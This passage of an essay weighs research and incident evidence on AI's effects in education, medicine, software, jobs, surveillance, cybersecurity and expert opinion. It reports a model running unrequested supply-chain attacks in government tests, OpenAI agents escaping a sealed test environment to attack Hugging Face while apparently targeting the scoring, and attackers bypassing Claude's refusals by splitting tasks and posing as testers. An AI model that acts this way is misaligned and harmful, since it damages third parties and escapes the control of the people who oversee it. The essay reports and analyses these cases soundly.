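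Across 14 earlier experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate a modest average gain of 0.19 SD on tests taken without AI, with clear gains in some experiments and clear losses in others. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review, found 52 studies that could establish cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), the studies generally favoured AI that explains over AI that completes the work, but neither kind of use helped consistently. Susanna Loeb, one of the reviewers, compared the question to asking whether paper is good or bad for learning and said "it depends on how you're using it".

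### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI study of breast-cancer screening, one of the largest randomised trials of AI, tested a specialised image-reading program rather than a general-purpose model. It is therefore evidence about what a learning algorithm can do when given suitable data and a well-defined task.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to ordinary or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a program marked suspicious areas and gave each image a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a screening has found nothing.

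*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase in this rate of 20% or more, and they could. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

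The other results are better supported. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

These figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Doctors might have found some of the other 65 at the next screening, and some might never have made anyone ill. Deaths from breast cancer matter more to patients than either count, but comparing deaths would take much longer. Even so, MASAI is the best evidence here for the benefits Domingos hopes for. It also shows that checking a medical result can be slow, since the final answer came almost five years after the first woman joined.

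### Software developers

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested whether general-purpose AI models saved programmers time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large public software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether the developers could use AI for each task.

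The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by about 20%. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had not been given AI also overestimated its benefit. The students guessed that it would have raised their marks a week later by 25.5 percentage points, but the real gain was 3.9.

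Sixteen developers working on code they knew well are not typical of programmers, and the models have improved since. METR therefore began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

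METR considered even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks from the trial. Suppose every task takes an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer holds back all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving.

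So the effect probably changed sign within a year. Measuring what developers produce with AI in ordinary work requires field data.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The drug-design demonstration of 2022 did not show whether AI would help an untrained person do the physical work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, using harmless versions of laboratory tasks needed to work with viruses. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025.

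The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core set of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

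The trial was too small to show that AI gives no help. If AI had doubled the chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. The result does count against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. It also gives less reason to expect such models to train new laboratory workers quickly, since making a vaccine requires many of the same skills as making a weapon.

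### Persuasion

A persuasive model could help people give up smoking or talk them into giving away their savings. Kobi Hackenburg, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has led several large experiments on what makes models persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), he and his colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

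Nobody told the models to lie, but their objective rewarded changing people's minds and left out accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are a stronger result than a change of opinion in a questionnaire, because giving money away costs people something.

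However, participants in an experiment have agreed to talk, while most people can ignore a message from a stranger. If a model is three times as persuasive as a canvasser but people are only a quarter as likely to talk to it, it raises 25% less money for each person it approaches. It could still raise far more in total, for a fraudster as well as a charity, because it can approach millions of people cheaply.

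### Cyber tests without human participants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also evaluates whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Because these evaluations have no human participants, they can show what a model does in a simulated network but not how much it helps attackers. Measuring that would require comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who don't.

In September 2026, the institute reported on its tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside the exercise, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or services that the victim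 relies on.

This result bears more on misalignment than on misuse. Domingos expects AI systems to stay within the limits people set, but the newer model exceeded them more than four times as often. The test was a simulation, and the testers had removed one of the developer's safeguards, so the figures do not predict how often the model would do this in normal use. Still, filters that block users' dangerous requests would not necessarily stop a system that attacks without being asked.

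### What trials leave out

Small trials can't measure rare events. If none of 1,000 participants does something harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 300,000 people among 100 million users. If one person in a million would use AI to cause a catastrophe, researchers would need about three million participants to have a 95% chance of including one. That person might not volunteer, and an ethical researcher would stop them before they caused harm. Averages can also hide the cases that matter most, because AI could make no difference to nearly all novices and still help one capable, determined group overcome its last obstacle.

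Trials also usually hold institutions fixed. A trial of electric motors in 1895 would probably have found small savings, because factory owners had not yet redesigned their buildings around the motors. Schools are only beginning to adapt to AI. Education Week reports that New York City has banned student-facing generative AI for younger pupils and limited it in high schools. Universities could bring back supervised exams, which would give students more reason to learn the material. Adaptation can also make things worse. If hospitals respond to AI by training fewer radiologists, they may later have too few people able to notice its mistakes.

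Some harms also take longer to appear than most trials last. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished it 30% sooner, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. The full drop in entrance exam scores appeared only after about two years. The students chose when to start using AI, so this was not a randomised trial, and something else may have changed for them at the same time. Still, it suggests that a study lasting a week or a term could miss much of the damage.

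The models in a trial are usually out of date by the time anyone reads the results. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of the tasks models can complete with 80% reliability in METR's tests was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 27-fold in 20 months.

Better models would not change every result in the same direction. Using a statistical model, Bastani and colleagues estimate that a plain assistant that never made mistakes would have raised practice marks in the Turkish school about as much as the tutor version did. Their estimate of its effect on exam marks is too uncertain to show whether the harm would remain. Researchers could settle this by repeating the trial with each new generation of AI, if enough people were still willing to go without it.

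## What deployed AI systems have done so far

To measure AI's effects on mathematics, employment or crime, researchers have to count what happens in ordinary use, where access to AI isn't randomly assigned. These counts can cover millions of people and include harms that no ethical trial would allow. But the company that sells a system often does the counting, and someone has to estimate what would have happened without AI.

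### Seven hundred mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics should suit Domingos's argument about checking better than any other science, because a computer can verify a proof written out in full. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced largely by a model it has not released. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related papers. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science.

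OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, if a paper claimed that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its Lean file proved this only for numbers up to 1,000, Lean would accept the file.

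Within a day or so of releasing 722 papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, and more may contain errors, since nobody can referee 722 papers in a day. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

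A correct proof is also worth less if nobody can learn from it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Others doubt that anyone had been asking some of the questions, which are so specific that the model may have generated them. But Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

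The number of failures matters too. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. On the day he saw the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but did not disclose how many others it had spent $2,000 on without success (Willison, 2026). If it had tried 100 problems, each success would have cost up to $20,000. In October, OpenAI published figures on how many problems it had attempted. Sutherland wants it to name the unsolved ones as well.

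Models have improved greatly since October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. A year later, the dispute is over how many of several hundred new results are right and how much they matter. A good part of these results has passed a mechanical check, so even a sceptic should accept that a model can now produce some new mathematics.

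### Who gets the credit

As with Haber's process, the benefit of an AI discovery depends on how soon someone else would have made it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that writing it out formally and verifying it took another 17. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The model may have brought the solution forward by decades, or by perhaps a few months or years if the two were close to one of their own.

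A similar dispute followed in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that its agents had found an unusual enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA sequence database for enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500, which the company narrowed to the 20 most interesting, and one agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

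Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, then told reporters that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that his group had been sharing its research with Claude. The agents may have drawn on what the group typed, or they could have found the pattern in the DNA database independently. Even if they found it independently, Mestre's group already had the result, so the agents' contribution was to make it public sooner.

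Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and no journal has reviewed the work. Outside scientists called the result interesting but preliminary. Shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement, as investors reacted to a medical benefit that has not reached any patient and may never do so. For now, the result is a promising observation rather than an established benefit of AI.

These cases support Amodei's hope that AI can speed up research, but only in its early stages. Unlike a proof, which is finished once somebody has checked it, an enzyme needs years of laboratory work and clinical trials before it becomes a treatment.

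### More code and a little more software

Software offers far more data than science, because programmers' tools record nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company met the target, as the average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

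AI may have caused only part of the increase. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they attributed a factor of 1.46 to AI instead of 2.09. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, estimated average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. They also consider their results closer to a best case than to an industry average, because the company had given its staff unlimited access to AI tools.

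They checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that the typical pull request had nearly doubled in size. But the company's spending on its main AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. AI programs also took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a colleague commented fell from 39% to 21%.

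The company reversed accepted changes no more often than before, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But reversals reveal only the faults that somebody notices quickly. Human review has also declined elsewhere. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large sample from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in 2,135 projects from AI developers and other large organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests and typically eight percentage points fewer of those made with AI. The rate fell below 30% for people who ran fleets of AI agents. Domingos expects people to check what AI produces, but in these cases they checked a smaller share of the work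 when AI produced more of it.

The company and its customers may not have gained much from the extra code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of AI tools saved 180% more batches of changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that other people can install.

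Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links. A release needs both code and human work such as reviewing and deciding what to publish, and more of one does little to replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one input can't replace the other at all. In a simple version that gives both inputs equal weight, output is

*Y* = (½ *C*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

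where *C* is the amount of code and *H* is the amount of human work, both set to 1 at the start. If AI doubles the code and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further. Output would double only if human work also increased, or if AI took over that part as well.

Released software benefits people only if someone uses it. The study looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose broadly from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never gained even a small audience. Perhaps the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to discover them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may provide much of the value.

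*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' code contributions by 3.6%. That is a larger effect than one would infer from app use, but a smaller one than one would infer from lines of code. Larger gains may come after companies reorganise, as they did when factories adopted electric motors, but nobody has measured them yet.

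### Jobs for young workers

The clearest sign of a loss comes from American payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month until June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or perform, and programming and customer service rank high.

Researchers found that in June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap combines a decline of about 11% in the exposed jobs with growth of about 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers each group had in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the exposed group had about 89 by June 2026 and the other about 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. Companies reduced employment in the exposed jobs mostly by hiring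 fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Part of it disappears when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that hiring of junior staff started to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. He suspects remote work, perhaps because companies prefer not to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they account for remote work, and that it has kept growing. It is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where workers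 mainly use AI to help them.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a large government survey from June, July and August 2026 to look for signs that AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. The graduates' unemployment rate had not spiked compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* gives the rate as 7.3%, higher than in the previous summer but within the normal range.

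Both findings can be true. Suppose 100 graduates want to become programmers. In one year 60 succeed, and in a later year only 50 do, while ten more take jobs in cafés instead. Employment of young programmers has fallen by a sixth, but unemployment has not changed. Unemployment figures would not show this loss even if AI caused all of it. They do rule out the claim that AI has already put a large share of new graduates out of work.

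The loss may also fall on different people than the debate assumes. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the number of workers under 30 and the number without degrees fell in exposed occupations, while the number of graduates rose. Unemployment among graduates in those occupations still rose by about half a percentage point, which suggests that more of them were changing jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online marketplace, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming had grown by 24%.

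The evidence makes it fairly likely that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, but unlikely that it has reduced overall employment so far. If AI is the cause, the harm comes from using the technology as intended, as it did with the tomato harvester.

### Watching protesters

Domingos said that citizens could use learning algorithms against a surveillance state. The best evidence so far comes from China's use of facial recognition, a narrower kind of machine learning. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared local records of unrest with government contracts for AI. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial recognition, and where they bought more, less unrest followed. The firms that won the contracts also developed more products for commercial customers afterward and were more likely to export.

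This result is strong because it shows an effect on citizens' behavior as well as on government purchases. It also complicates the idea that people eliminate the bad uses and build on the good ones, since the government's purchases helped pay for commercial innovation. "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI", a second 2023 paper by the same group, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

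People have since begun using general-purpose models to help develop surveillance tools. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool for monitoring social media. The users described the tool as a way to watch for anti-Chinese protests in Western countries. The case shows that they intended to monitor protests and that ChatGPT gave them some help, but nobody knows whether the tool worked or whether it harmed any protesters. Protesters also use AI, for example to translate and spread information, and no study has compared how much each side has gained.

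### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. China's government denied involvement.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. If labour were the only limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many campaigns with this help. The model had been trained to refuse such requests, but the attackers got around this by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. The model's mistakes slowed them down, as it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public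 information as secret.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in being seen to catch misuse and in its models seeming powerful. Security researchers complained that the company published too little technical detail for others to confirm the account. State hackers could also have attacked the same organisations without AI, as they had done for years. The report shows that skilled people can hand most of an attack to a general-purpose model, but not how many more organisations they broke into as a result.

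Domingos had this sort of misuse in mind, and part of his prediction came true. Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the organisations, though only after some of the break-ins. It could do this because the attackers were using a model that ran on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic would not have had this control if the attackers had trained their own model.

### Agents that attacked another company

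The most serious known case without a malicious user happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents broke out of the test environment, which was meant to be sealed, and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

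OpenAI published a technical report in August, along with an independent investigation by METR. About 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Researchers had warned for years that a system trained to score well might target the scoring itself.

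People contributed to this harm by training agents to hack and building an environment they could escape. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a rule against malicious users would not have prevented the attack. The incident happened during a developer's internal testing, before any customer was involved. The number of agents and the week between the attack and OpenAI's diagnosis are more worrying than the damage, because they suggest a developer can lose track of what its systems are doing.

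One incident does not show how often agents exceed their limits. Developers run enormous numbers of agents, and most comply. METR and OpenAI could reconstruct this case because the agents left records, and a more capable system might leave fewer.

### What defenders gained

Defenders use the same models to find flaws in software before attackers do. Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code of the web browser Firefox and found 22 security flaws. Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them as highly severe and fixed most of the 22 in its next release. The researchers then spent about $4,000 trying to make the model turn flaws into working attacks. It succeeded in only two cases, against a test browser with some protections removed.

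At that time, the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured the defender. This may not last, since both tasks need many of the same skills. Willison mentions that Anthropic later spent $100,000 on computing to have Claude Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and that it found some. A cryptographic weakness can take longer to fix than a bug in one browser, because many products may depend on the same method.

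A repaired flaw counts as a benefit only if somebody would otherwise have used it. If attackers had a 5% chance of finding each of the 22 Firefox flaws before anyone fixed it, the search prevented about one dangerous discovery on average. If the chance was 50%, it prevented 11. Google reported a clearer case in July 2025, saying that its AI agent Big Sleep had helped find a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, when attackers already knew about it and were preparing to use it.

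Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicted this pattern, in which better searching helps the side that can repair what it finds. Firefox is unusually easy to defend because it has a professional security team and updates itself on most people's computers. A hospital with old equipment may wait years for a repair, and in the meantime attackers can learn from the published fix where to look. No public data show whether AI has made successful attacks more or less common, so people who claim that defenders are winning rely on counts of repaired flaws, and those who claim that attackers are winning rely on a few reported campaigns.

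### Which harms somebody intended

The table sorts the main cases by what the people involved were trying to do.

| Case | What people wanted | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition after protests | To prevent more protests | Courts, elections or foreign pressure that can restrain the government |
| Espionage with Claude | To steal information | Monitoring of accounts, stronger defences |
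| Fewer junior jobs, so far as AI is the cause | To get work done more cheaply | Paid training, help for people starting out |
| Less human review of code | To keep up with more code | More reviewers, or slower acceptance of changes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | To measure agents' hacking ability | Better containment, agents that respect limits |

In the first two cases, someone used the technology for a harmful purpose. The espionage case fits Domingos's account well, but the surveillance case fits it badly because the user was the authority that would normally restrain such use.

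In the other three cases, everyone involved had an ordinary aim. Choices about use still matter a great deal, because companies can decide how many beginners to train and a developer can decide how securely to run its tests. These cases are therefore consistent with the claim that the outcome depends on people. But they also show that a society could stop every criminal and spy and still suffer real losses. In the Hugging Face case, the people in charge did not know there was anything to stop.

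### Why the counts cannot be added up

The first obstacle to calculating whether the proofs and repaired flaws outweigh the lost jobs and stolen files is that they have no common unit. Suppose AI brings a city 300 extra software releases and eliminates 20 entry-level jobs. People who agree on those numbers can still disagree about whether the city is better off. Someone who thinks a job is worth ten releases finds a net gain of 100 releases, while someone who thinks it is worth 20 finds a net loss of 100.

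Reporting is uneven as well. Companies announce their discoveries quickly, while successful spies keep their operations secret. Ten reported AI-run espionage campaigns would imply a total of 20 if investigators catch half of them, but 200 if they catch one in twenty. Benefits can also go unrecorded, such as when a chatbot helps a patient understand a diagnosis or a security repair prevents an attack.

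*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. An employer can stop hiring in a month, but a new kind of company takes years to grow. If so, a count made in 2026 would make AI look worse for workers than it will turn out to be. In science, early counts may make AI look better than it is, since companies announce results before anyone has checked them or found a use for them.

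Some effects would also count as both benefits and harms. AI-written code that lets a company produce more may also be why it hired fewer beginners, whose parents may be among the customers paying lower prices. Adding up the results of separate studies would count some parts of a change several times and miss others.

Finally, a total of the harms and benefits of existing AI would not apply to a general learning algorithm, whose largest effects might be of a kind that has not happened yet. An engineered epidemic could outweigh all the harms recorded so far, and a cure for a common cancer could outweigh all the benefits, but no count through 2026 includes either.

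## What experts and the public expect

Counts of past effects exclude those that haven't happened yet, so researchers have also asked people what they expect. The large survey closest to this question comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, also wrote the case study of Szilard. The group has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016.

### Optimists who take disaster seriously

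Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. To show how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run", they divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (such as human extinction).

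In 2023, 68% of respondents were optimists, meaning they gave good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, who considered bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Most researchers therefore agree with Domingos about which result is more likely. They may still disagree with him about whether the discovery is worth making, since the imaginary respondent could think a 60% chance of benefits doesn't justify an 8% chance of extinction. Like Bostrom's calculations, the answers apply to a general learning algorithm only if it would lead to machines that outperform people at everything.

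AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

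The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% between 2023 and 2024, so the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or more, even if very few have changed their minds. Across the three versions of the question, that share rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

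A quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety, so Hanania goes too far in concluding from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything.

More respondents were seriously concerned about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals, which fits Domingos's emphasis on how people use AI. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and around 70% thought the same of dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses. At most 46% thought so of powerful AI with the wrong goals. The question did not separate likelihood from severity, so respondents may have meant that misuse is more likely or that it would be worse.

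### Why experts are more hopeful than the public

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults, according to eWeek. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. The table shows Pew's question about long-term effects alongside similar ones. The 2026 figures come from *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares its results with Pew's, and from a poll by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

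| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Share expecting a good effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Humanity in the long run | 68% |
| Pew, published 2025 | AI experts | The United States over 20 years | 56% |
| Pew, published 2025 | US public | The United States over 20 years | 17% |
| *Do as I Say*, published 2026 | AI practitioners | Long-term impact | 33% |
| *Do as I Say*, published 2026 | Public | Long-term impact | 10% |
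| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Humanity in the long run | 48.5% |

The expert surveys from 2023 to 2026 covered different groups and used different wording, so their figures do not show that optimism collapsed. The Cybernews figure, based on only 103 respondents, could also easily be ten points too high or too low. The gap between experts and the public is more reliable because it appears in both studies that put the same question to the two groups.

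Part of the gap probably comes from what each group stands to gain. Experts earn their living from AI, and people who think it is harmful are less likely to choose that career. Someone who answers phones for a bank could lose that job to AI and gain only slightly cheaper banking. Differences between the surveys may also reflect the time spans they cover, since job losses could come before new cures.

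The public is gloomier about AI than experts are, even though it expects less progress. Portfolio cites a Forecasting Research Institute panel in which the public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of questions. The median member of the public thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 18% for the experts. People who expect AI to achieve little have less reason to expect great benefits from it, but they can still expect it to spread lies. But Pew Research Center found that both the public and experts wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short.

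Polls in other countries have mostly been about work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey from December 2024 in which 65% of people worldwide expected AI to cost jobs and 43% expected it to create them. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% expected both. People who expect job losses therefore do not necessarily believe that AI will do more harm than good.

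People can fear a technology and still like using it. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The 53% can't be compared with the researchers' median of 10%, because one person might call a 20% chance "somewhat likely" and another might reserve the phrase for a 60% chance.

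### Statements, resignations and pauses

Survey respondents are anonymous and risk nothing by answering, but people who sign a statement or leave a job over their views risk their reputation or income.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Someone who expects enormous benefits from superintelligence could sign the statement, because it concerns when to build it. Similarly, under Bostrom's timing model, it is often better to wait, even for something people would very much like to have.

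AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

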